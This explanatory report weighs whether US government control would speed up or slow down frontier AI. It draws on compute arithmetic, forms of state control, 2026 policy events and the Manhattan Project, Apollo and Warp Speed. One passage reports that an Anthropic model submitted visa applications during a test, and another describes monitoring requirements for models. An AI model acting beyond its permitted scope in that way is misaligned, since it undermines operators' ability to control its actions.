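# Would government control speed up or slow down frontier AI progress?

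## What would count as government control, and what would it mean for AI to go faster?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In the United States, private companies do nearly all of this work. The largest developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of them train their models at least partly on Nvidia chips. Their main competitors abroad are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

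Politicians, officials and researchers disagree about whether the US government should take charge of frontier AI development, and part of the disagreement is about speed. Some expect government control to speed up progress because the government could concentrate money, chips and talent on one goal, as it did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Others expect it to slow progress through friction, meaning delays from rules, approvals, security clearances, contracting and reorganization.

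### The four inputs to progress

Capability progress is how quickly the best models become able to do harder tasks, whoever builds them. It depends on compute, algorithms, data and skilled people.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the compute that goes into training a language model is

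C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) at work on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, C comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 100,000 chips finish the job in about 35 days, and half as many chips need ten weeks. Developers also spend compute on experiments and on serving customers, so the supply of chips, buildings and electricity limits how much they can try in a year.

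Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model. A better method reaches the same ability with fewer FLOP, so researchers often multiply the two inputs together and call the result "effective compute". A developer that doubles its chips and halves the FLOP needed for a given result has four times as much effective compute. Unlike chips, algorithms are easy to copy, and they spread through papers and through employees who change jobs.

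Data includes text, images, code and practice tasks whose answers a program can check. It also includes records of how people use a product, and a developer without customers has none of its own. Skilled people are the researchers and engineers who choose the experiments and keep the machines running. The distinction between people and compute is starting to weaken, because more chips can stand in for more researchers insofar as models do research. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on how models are getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention.

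Existing law gives the government more control over some of these inputs than others. The president can order a supplier to serve a favored buyer first, but there is no comparable peacetime power to make researchers stay in their jobs or come up with good ideas.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

Broadly defined, government control is state power over what AI developers build and when. The weakest form is the purchase contract, where the state's influence depends on how much the seller wants its business. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt commercial technology for their missions (summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The state can also use its purchases to put pressure on a developer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over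 the company's refusal to support mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

A minority share stake goes a step further. The leading example is the 10 percent stake the government took in the chip manufacturer Intel in 2025. According to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the money came from leftover grants under a 2022 semiconductor law, so Congress did not have to vote new funds. The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but did not give it a board seat. Mallaby also recounts a press report that the commerce secretary called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel as a supplier, a kind of influence that does not appear in the terms of a share purchase.

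Another form of control is review, in which officials examine a model, usually before its public release. Officials can block a launch under a mandatory scheme but not under a voluntary one, such as the 30-day review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The United States has a mandatory scheme for new medicines, which companies may not sell there until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

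A priority rating requires a supplier to fill an order before its other customers' orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president impose these ratings. In 2007, the Pentagon gave its highest rating to mine-resistant trucks for Iraq so that their makers could get steel and tires before other buyers. For AI, the government could use a rating to decide whose data center gets chips first, without taking ownership of any company.

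In a single national project, one state-backed body does all of a country's frontier training, after the government either merges the developers or closes all but one. The United States has never done this for AI. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, in which the Army brought scattered atomic research under one command starting in 1942.

Full ownership is at the far end of the range of government control. The United States came close to it in the financial crisis of 2008, when, by Patterson and Mallaby's account, Washington ended up with about 92 percent of the insurer AIG and 60 percent of General Motors. It had sold both holdings by about 2013. A government can also control companies without owning them. In December 1917, President Woodrow Wilson put the country's railroads under federal control for the war, but the shareholders kept ownership, and the companies got their lines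 back in 1920.

The order is rough because it ranks forms of control by formal authority rather than effect. For example, an agency that could halt a training run would have more say over frontier AI than a shareholder with a tenth of the stock. Governments can also combine several forms.

### Why "nationalization" hides the differences

Strictly, nationalization transfers ownership or full command of a company to the state, but people used the word more broadly in the 2026 debate. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) uses the word in this strict sense. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) applies it to Republicans who wanted the government to hold shares. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling fellow executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", but he didn't specify which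 powers he expected the state to take.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) says the word "nationalization" "can obscure as much as it clarifies". It proposes more exact questions: who has custody of a model, who may use it, who can release it, and who decides when company and state disagree. Seizing a company is the most extreme form of control. Analysts call the less extreme forms "soft nationalization", in which the state gains increasing say over developers through rules, contracts and access while the shareholders keep their shares.

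The Cairo Review predicts that government control will increase in stages. In the first, visibility, developers report on their models, large computing clusters and security incidents. In the second, conditional permission, officials can restrict certain releases or uses. The third, operational integration, includes classified development work, priority access to chips and power, and government direction over how developers use their capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

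The reasoning is partly practical. Frontier developers are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly. The sequence is still a forecast, and The Cairo Review acknowledges that a sudden shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, could make a government skip steps.

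Like "nationalization" itself, "soft nationalization" is a somewhat broad term. It covers both a reporting rule and government control over how a company uses its computing capacity, which are very unlikely to have the same effect on speed. A reporting rule takes some staff time, while control over computing capacity could change which models get trained at all. A claim that government control would speed AI up or slow it down therefore has to be about a specific form of control.

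### Faster than what?

Whether government control speeds up AI should be judged against what would have happened without it. For frontier AI, the natural baseline is private developers continuing with the money they can raise, the chips they can buy and the modest government involvement that already exists. A state project can spend heavily and produce impressive models and still be slower than that baseline. If it reaches a level of capability in 2030 that private developers would have reached in 2029, government control has delayed that capability by a year.

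Nobody can observe that second date. The answer can also differ from one capability to the next, even for the same policy. Suppose that a takeover stops useful work for a period d while the government reorganizes the developers, and that work afterwards goes s times as fast as it would have. A capability that private developers would have reached after time T₀ then arrives after

T = d + T₀ / s

Suppose d is six months and s is 1.25, numbers invented for illustration. The takeover would then delay a capability that was one year away, which would now take 1.3 years, but bring forward one that was five years away, which would take 4.5. The break-even point is two and a half years. So someone who thinks the decisive capabilities are close should worry more about the initial disruption than someone who thinks they are a decade off, even if the two agree about everything else.

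Capability progress is easy to confuse with the date of public release and with the lead, the time by which one country or developer is ahead of its nearest rival. A government could hold back a finished model for months while developers trained its successor, and the public would see a slowdown that had not occurred in the laboratory. For the lead, suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and government control delays the Americans by a year. The worldwide frontier then slips by only six months, because the Chinese developers reach the same capabilities first, and the United States loses its lead.

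Safety also depends on more than the speed of AI progress. The safety margin is the safety work finished, and the time left to act on it, before a dangerous capability arrives. It depends on how fast capability work and safety work each proceed, and government control could change both rates. Suppose that a dangerous capability is 36 months away and the safety work needed to handle it will take 40 months, so that it finishes four months late. If friction makes both take a quarter longer, the capability arrives after 45 months and the safety work is ready after 50. The safety work is then five months late, so the margin is slightly worse even though AI has slowed down. If friction delays only the capability work by the same amount, the safety work is ready with five months to spare. A faster state project could likewise have a better or worse margin than private developers, depending on how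 much of its effort went into safety.

### Where the United States stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier developer. It had received several proposals for greater control, some of them bold, and had adopted a few mild measures.

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress but cannot bind it. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and asked for the top priority rating for the goods that AI development requires. Despite the program's name, these are two of the weaker forms of control, and the commission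 did not call for the government to own the developers or merge them.

Government stakes in AI companies became a subject of public debate in mid-2026. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that the companies would pay in shares, not cash, and that the shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, objected the same day that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching officials on some form of government stake for months, and by early July OpenAI had offered 5 percent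 of the company.

The two figures imply very different degrees of control. A 5 percent holder can seldom decide anything alone, but a fund with half the votes and a seat on every board could in practice choose a company's managers, which comes close to nationalization in the strict sense. Altman and Sanders both presented a public stake as a way to share the wealth that AI creates, and neither plan had much to do with speed. Mallaby suspects that Altman also wanted to show investors that Washington backed a company that was losing money. Sanders's tax would at first leave developers' cash, and so their chip budgets, untouched, but investors might not keep financing companies after losing half their holdings.

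On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies are to set up: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. The text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

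On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has no laboratory and trains no models. It first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notice of such incidents.

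The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One member is also building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and other failures. This is a mostly voluntary version of what The Cairo Review calls the visibility stage.

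On 3 December the Force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

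## Why were the Manhattan Project and Apollo so fast?

People who expect government control to speed up AI usually have two programs in mind. The Manhattan Project took 34 months to get from the appointment of its commander, General Leslie Groves, in September 1942 to the first atomic explosion in July 1945. Apollo landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, a little over eight years after President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for the attempt. The bomb cost about $2.2 billion at the time. Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

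Neither program took an enormous share of the economy. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for the Moon program. The same shares today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. The 0.8 percent is the whole budget of NASA, the civilian space agency, which also had other projects. Apollo alone peaked at 0.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The two figures are consistent because NASA took about 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*, and the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's share at half that.

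Its figure for the bomb, also 0.4 percent, is less reliable because it treats 1946, after the war had ended, as the peak year. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), spending had already reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, an annual rate of about half a percent of GDP.

### The bomb's slow start

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and American physicists began studying fission within weeks. The federal government moved cautiously. Its Uranium Committee first met in October 1939, and it did not provide its first money, $6,000, until February 1940. University scientists did most of the work in these years, largely with money from private foundations, and by 1941 some were complaining that the committee was too slow.

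The early researchers still answered several questions that the later project depended on. By March 1940 they had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. In early 1941 chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium, a new element that a nuclear reactor could make from ordinary uranium. That July a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. When the Army took over in the summer of 1942, it inherited a theory of how the weapon would work and a short list of ways to make the material, and the 34-month figure doesn't include the time spent on that earlier work.

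The Army's first few months went badly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a good site in Tennessee until it could be studied further, and the project struggled to get scarce materials. Groves took over on 17 September and within two days had moved to acquire the site. The president, the budget and the war had not changed, so the episode is close to a test of what authority alone can do. But it is only one episode, and Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, was an exceptionally forceful manager. Another general with the same powers might have been no faster than Marshall.

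Groves used deadlines to force decisions. On 5 October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists designing the plutonium reactor a week to settle on a plan, because he thought a wrong decision was better than none. They chose a reactor cooled with helium. This was the wrong choice, but work on the alternatives had continued, and by late February 1943, less than five months later, the engineers had switched to a reactor cooled with water.

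### Factories before the science

A chemical company would normally prove a process in the laboratory, then build a small pilot plant, then design a full-size factory. The Manhattan Project overlapped these steps. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

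The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, drawn up between the government and DuPont, shows how much plutonium production had to grow. Hanford, in Washington State, was supposed to make about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943, people had made only four-millionths of a pound in total. DuPont was building a much smaller trial reactor in Tennessee at the same time, so its engineers had to design Hanford without the trial reactor's results.

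DuPont did not want the job. Its managers stressed that they knew nothing about the field, and they accepted only after the government insisted, for a fee of one dollar above costs. Groves wanted the company because it could build on a huge scale. The Department of Energy says DuPont had earlier built a gunpowder plant and a town for 30,000 workers. According to the National Park Service, the Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 people for Hanford between 1943 and 1945. Other companies built and ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

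Industrial caution also helped. The scientists had planned a reactor with about 1,500 fuel tubes, and DuPont's engineers added room for about 500 more. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of fission absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped. The memorandum had listed this danger a year earlier. Fuel in the extra tubes overcame the problem, and without them DuPont might have had to build a new reactor.

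Skipping the pilot stage also caused delays. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used magnets to separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. In January 1943 Groves demanded that its first unit run by July. It started up in the autumn, but tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut it down in December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed some of these faults, but building and running one would also have taken time. Skipping the pilot saves time only if repairs to the full-size plant take less time than the pilot would have taken, and nobody can now check that for Y-12.

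### Several routes at once

In May 1942 the scientists leading the bomb work could not tell which of four ways of making the material was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. The four were magnets, centrifuges, porous barriers that let the lighter uranium gas through faster, and reactors that made plutonium instead. In November the project dropped centrifuges, whose parts kept breaking, and went straight to full-size plants for the other three.

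The logic is easy to put in numbers. If each of n routes has an independent chance p of being ready in time, the chance that at least one of them is ready is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route had a 40 percent chance of working, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one of three would work is 78 percent. This calculation treats the routes as independent, but the real ones were not fully independent because they competed for the same workers and materials.

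The separation methods also ended up being used together. By the spring of 1944 the magnets were unreliable and nobody could make a good enough barrier. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, told Groves that the Navy was building a small plant that separated uranium with heat. Groves ordered a version more than 20 times as large and used its slightly enriched output to feed the magnets. The project's leaders had earlier judged the heat method too slow, and Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project. The method was available in 1944 because the Navy had kept funding it separately, which counts against the idea that a single command is always fastest.

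Los Alamos also hedged by working on two bomb designs. The simpler one was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they were large enough to explode. The other, implosion, surrounded the material with explosives that squeezed it from all sides. Implosion looked difficult, and the head of the weapons group gave it low priority. It got more attention after the mathematician John von Neumann suggested late in 1943 that a faster, more even squeeze would need less material.

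The plutonium gun then failed because plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons on its own. These neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they met. Glenn Seaborg, whose group had identified plutonium, had warned of this, but Los Alamos could not confirm it until the trial reactor in Tennessee produced samples. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month around implosion, which still looked like a long shot. Scientists successfully tested a plutonium implosion bomb within a year, on 16 July 1945.

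The Manhattan Project's parallel routes mostly protected it against the failure of any one route and sped up the supply of bombs after the first. Uranium alone would have produced a first bomb at about the same time, because the uranium gun was on course for August 1945 regardless of the plutonium work. The Army dropped a bomb of that type on Hiroshima on 6 August, but Groves expected only one or two more by the end of the year. If Los Alamos had worked only on the plutonium gun, it would have had no workable design in July 1944 and would have had to start implosion from nothing. Even with the earlier experiments, implosion took another year. The government had to commit the money in 1942, before anyone knew which routes it would need.

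### What the AAA rating did

James Conant, who was president of Harvard and helped oversee the Manhattan Project, said in a 1965 interview that getting the top wartime priority rating, AAA, had been a turning point (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *James B. Conant's Interview*).

The AAA rating, however, applied only to individual orders. Nine days after taking over, Groves obtained the power to use it on orders that would otherwise arrive too late. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army office that ran the work, records that the project's basic rating in July 1942 was AA-3, the same as for other war construction. It rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944, in step with the ratings of other construction. Having an ordinary rating helped to hide the project's importance.

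The project used this power on about $77 million of goods by March 1946, around 3.5 percent of its total cost. This share understates the effect, because one missing part can hold up a whole plant. In early 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric. About 80 percent of the company's orders already carried AA-1, so an AA-3 order would have waited behind them. The equipment arrived on time only because the order was upgraded to AAA.

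A priority rating moves one buyer up the queue and everyone else down, and it loses value as more buyers get it. It also cannot create materials that do not exist. The Y-12 magnets needed so much copper that supplying it would have hurt artillery shell production, so the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver instead. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months. The Washington office found suitable used ones at a Long Island aircraft factory that was losing its contracts, stationed an officer there to stop other agencies from taking them, and kept Army trucks ready to drive them west. The Manhattan District thought the project could not have succeeded without its priority. The District was judging its own work, but these examples make it plausible that priority saved months.

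### Apollo: money, and a shorter test program

When Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. Funding for Apollo rose tenfold in its first few years. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) reports that NASA's own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. Like the bomb, though, Apollo was a government project that companies mostly carried out. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the number of contractor employees on the program at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, and estimates that 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget in the 1960s was spent on contracts.

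On 11 April 1962 Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority, known as DX, as the National Archives' *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (1962) records. Officials had by then taken the DX rating away from Mercury, the earlier crewed program, partly so that the rating would keep its meaning.

Later that year NASA's leaders disagreed over whether more money would make Apollo faster. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted over $400 million extra. James Webb, the head of NASA, resisted. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* covers the White House meeting in November where they argued about it. Kennedy cared about beating the Soviet Union and told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." Webb worried that an all-out push would leave too few resources for projects outside Apollo that Apollo depended on, such as Centaur, a rocket stage on which engineers were learning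 to handle liquid hydrogen. He also expected that if the president declared Apollo to be of overriding importance, contractors would use the statement against him in negotiations.

Holmes resigned in 1963. His successor, George Mueller, found that the schedule really was slipping and that the first landing might not happen until 1971. To save time, Mueller cut back on testing. Engineers had planned to add and test the parts of each rocket step by step over many flights, so that they could easily trace a failure. Under Mueller's "all-up" method, the first flight carried every stage in working order. This made failures harder to diagnose, but one successful flight could replace several. NASA cut the planned uncrewed flights of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, from six to three, and flew only two. It also canceled all the crewed flights of the earlier Saturn I.

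The method was risky. On the second uncrewed Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two engines shut down early. NASA fixed the faults without another uncrewed test and sent three astronauts around the Moon on the next Saturn V that December.

### What could money buy?

The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, attributes much of Apollo's punctuality to early funding. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, so engineers could work on the hard problems first. According to NASA's analysis, more money in 1962 or later would probably not have led to an earlier landing. The Lunar Module, which took astronauts down to the surface, was the last piece to be ready. Its design team had enough people but had to solve some basic technical problems, and a version that could land was not available until the summer of 1969.

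The two views are compatible. Without the early surge, NASA could not have hired the staff or built the test stands, and 1971 might have been an optimistic date. Once it had them, the slowest component set the pace, and more spending on the others would have made little difference. The argument about the Lunar Module is hard to verify because Apollo had only one team building it. Groves might have spent the extra money on a second.

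Money let the Manhattan Project duplicate work, including building whole factories that might have proved useless. The Congressional Research Service gives an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the project's eventual cost. Groves could keep spending because he had the president's backing and almost nobody in Congress knew what the project was. His authority also let him choose contractors, get priority for parts and accept technical risks without waiting for a consensus. Mueller similarly used his authority to cut Apollo's test program, which required no extra money.

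The fixed goal made it easier to decide what to leave out. Groves expected scientists to ignore interesting questions unrelated to the bomb. Research on the hydrogen bomb continued at Los Alamos, but at low priority. Mueller could cancel the crewed Saturn I flights because a Moon landing did not require them.

### The slower programs

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are a poor sample of government projects. People remember them because they worked, and anyone who picks examples from memory will tend to miss the projects that failed. Looking only at successes also makes it impossible to tell which of their features mattered, since the failures may have had the same ones.

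One government project that failed was the nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1946 the American military began work on a reactor-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refueling. Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The heavy shielding needed to protect the crew made a useful aircraft very hard to design, and long-range missiles were meanwhile taking over much of the bomber's job. The sponsors also wavered between an early demonstration flight and a plane fit for combat. Spending averaged under $70 million a year, less than the Manhattan Project spent in a month at its height. The program therefore lacked the money and steady goal of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and it may also have faced a harder physical problem. Its failure shows that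 state sponsorship and a military purpose are not enough, but not which of these differences was decisive.

The energy programs of the 1970s are a better test of whether money made these projects fast. After the 1973 oil shock, the federal government funded research into new fuels and other energy technologies. The Congressional Research Service puts that spending at about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's yearly average. The results were generally less impressive. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. Unlike Apollo, the energy programs had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and they needed private buyers to want the result at the market price.

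NASA, which ran Apollo, was slower with its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket that Congress ordered in 2010 and wanted ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022. Those 12 years are longer than Apollo took from Kennedy's speech to the landing, even though the new rocket used engines and boosters derived from the Space Shuttle. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also ran late, but by two years or less, compared with almost six for the Space Launch System. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, thought a bomb possible in 1944, and NASA's October 1962 schedule had the first landing attempt in late 1967.

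The most obvious difference between NASA then and now is the budget. Dreier calculates that Apollo's spending peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money, while Artemis, the current Moon program that uses the rocket, has averaged about $6 billion since 2017. For most of that time, Artemis received roughly the same amount each year regardless of the problems its engineers faced. NASA's loss of about a fifth of its workforce in 2025 came too late to explain why the rocket missed its 2016 launch date.

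NASA's goal was also less settled than it had been during Apollo, and its managers had less freedom. In 2010 Congress specified a rocket before the government had settled where it would go. The destination was first an asteroid and then, from 2017, the Moon. The law also required NASA to reuse Shuttle contracts, parts and workers where practicable, which protected existing jobs but limited the choice of designs and suppliers. NASA no longer had a Soviet rival to make delays embarrassing. The testing approach does not explain much of the difference, since the Space Launch System also flew with all its stages working the first time.

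### Conditions the fast programs shared

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Nuclear aircraft | Space Launch System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1945 | 1961–1969 | 1946–1961, cancelled | 2010–2022 |
| Goal | A bomb in time for the war | A landing by the end of the decade | Changed between a test flight and a bomber | A rocket whose destination changed |
| Funding | Rose steeply | Rose tenfold within a few years | Modest | Roughly flat in later years |
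| Managers' freedom | Very wide | Wide | Split between military and atomic officials | Narrowed by law |

Nobody can work out how much money, goals and authority each contributed, because there are so few cases and the three tend to vary together. Political urgency probably caused all three. Fear of Germany and rivalry with the Soviet Union led presidents to spend heavily, tolerate waste and leave a manager in charge.

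Both fast programs also began when scientists understood the basic principles and could say what success would look like. This let managers divide the work among companies that already knew how to build large, complicated things, even though the engineering still had to be worked out, as the plutonium gun and the Lunar Module showed. The government was the only customer, so the product had to work but did not have to make a profit. No private industry was building atomic bombs or Moon rockets, so the government had little to disrupt when it took charge.

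## How did Operation Warp Speed accelerate vaccines without owning the companies?

Unlike atomic bombs and Moon rockets, vaccines were already made by private companies when COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, and the government did not buy or merge those companies. On 15 May 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed, which used contracts and a few emergency powers to speed up six privately developed vaccines. Critics of the plan pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years, according to the trade publication BioCentury. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first two of the six vaccines for emergency use that December, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

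### Why companies normally wait

A vaccine developer usually starts with animal studies, then runs three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 involves up to a few hundred, and phase 3 uses a much larger group to test whether the vaccine works. Large-scale manufacturing normally comes after approval. Two companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they take these steps one at a time partly to limit their financial risk. Each stage is expensive, especially the later ones, and each result helps a company judge whether the next stage is likely to succeed, according to GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021).

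Suppose that a factory costs K and the vaccine has a chance p of working. A company that builds before the trial results are in will waste, on average,

(1 − p) × K

For illustration, if K is $500 million and p is 30 percent, the expected waste is $350 million. In return, the company gets a few extra months of sales, which may not be worth it. For a country losing thousands of people a day, getting a vaccine a few months earlier is worth far more than $350 million. Warp Speed moved much of this expected loss from the companies to the government.

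### The tools

The program started by backing six vaccines, two on each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used mRNA molecules that instruct cells to make the virus's spike protein. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself. According to GAO, only the protein method had already been used in licensed vaccines.

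Like the Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb, the six vaccines were not fully independent. They all trained the immune system on the spike protein, so if that target had been a mistake, all six could have failed. After the first good trial results, Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientist, expected the other vaccines to work too because they shared that target, as Simunaci reports in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*.

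The most expensive tool was the advance purchase commitment, a contract to buy a product before anyone knows whether it works. Between March and November 2020, the government awarded about $12.8 billion for the development, manufacture or purchase of an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The government could end the contracts if a vaccine failed. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues found in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) that 92 percent of the $31.9 billion in federal money for the mRNA vaccines up to March 2022 bought doses.

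The government also funded production of five of the six vaccines while trials were still running. General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, told the Senate that this money paid to build or refurbish factories, train workers, and buy vials and syringes for each candidate (Perna's *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, 2021). Millions of doses were therefore ready to ship within 24 hours of authorization.

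Factories still had to compete for supplies. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had typically shipped within a week. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. Because all six vaccine candidates had ratings, the ratings helped their makers get supplies ahead of other customers more than ahead of each other.

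Officials wrote many of the contracts as "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from some federal procurement rules. These agreements covered about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion the government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. GAO's *Actions Needed to Enhance Transparency and Oversight of Selected Awards* (2021) found that agencies chose them largely for speed and that the flexibility somewhat reduced scrutiny.

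The military supplied logistics specialists, who worked inside factories and managed supply chains, and 16 Defense Department staff filled in as quality controllers at two plants. Other agencies sped up visas for foreign technicians and customs clearance for equipment. Perna's team also rehearsed deliveries with the states every week. According to *Maintaining Warp Speed*, central leadership also helped because the managers of individual vaccines could release money quickly, and developers preferred central leadership to the government's usual fragmented structure.

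### Vaccines on time, doses late

The program did better at developing vaccines than at making them in bulk. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged too high by a factor of about ten. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January and 226 million by 29 March.

Vaccination was even slower. By mid-January, 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. Perna told the Senate that giving the injections was outside the program's mission, although his staff helped the states plan for it. Speeding up the earlier steps had exposed this bottleneck, over which Warp Speed had much less control.

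### How much did the state add? Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer made similar vaccines on very different terms, so they offer a rough comparison.

| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US money for development | $430 million award in April 2020, more later | None |
| First purchase of 100 million doses | August 2020, $12.25 a dose plus a $3 bonus for early authorization | July 2020, $19.50 a dose |
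| Payment | At milestones, before authorization | On delivery, after authorization |
| Federal officials in the factories | Yes | No |
| Emergency authorization | 18 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |

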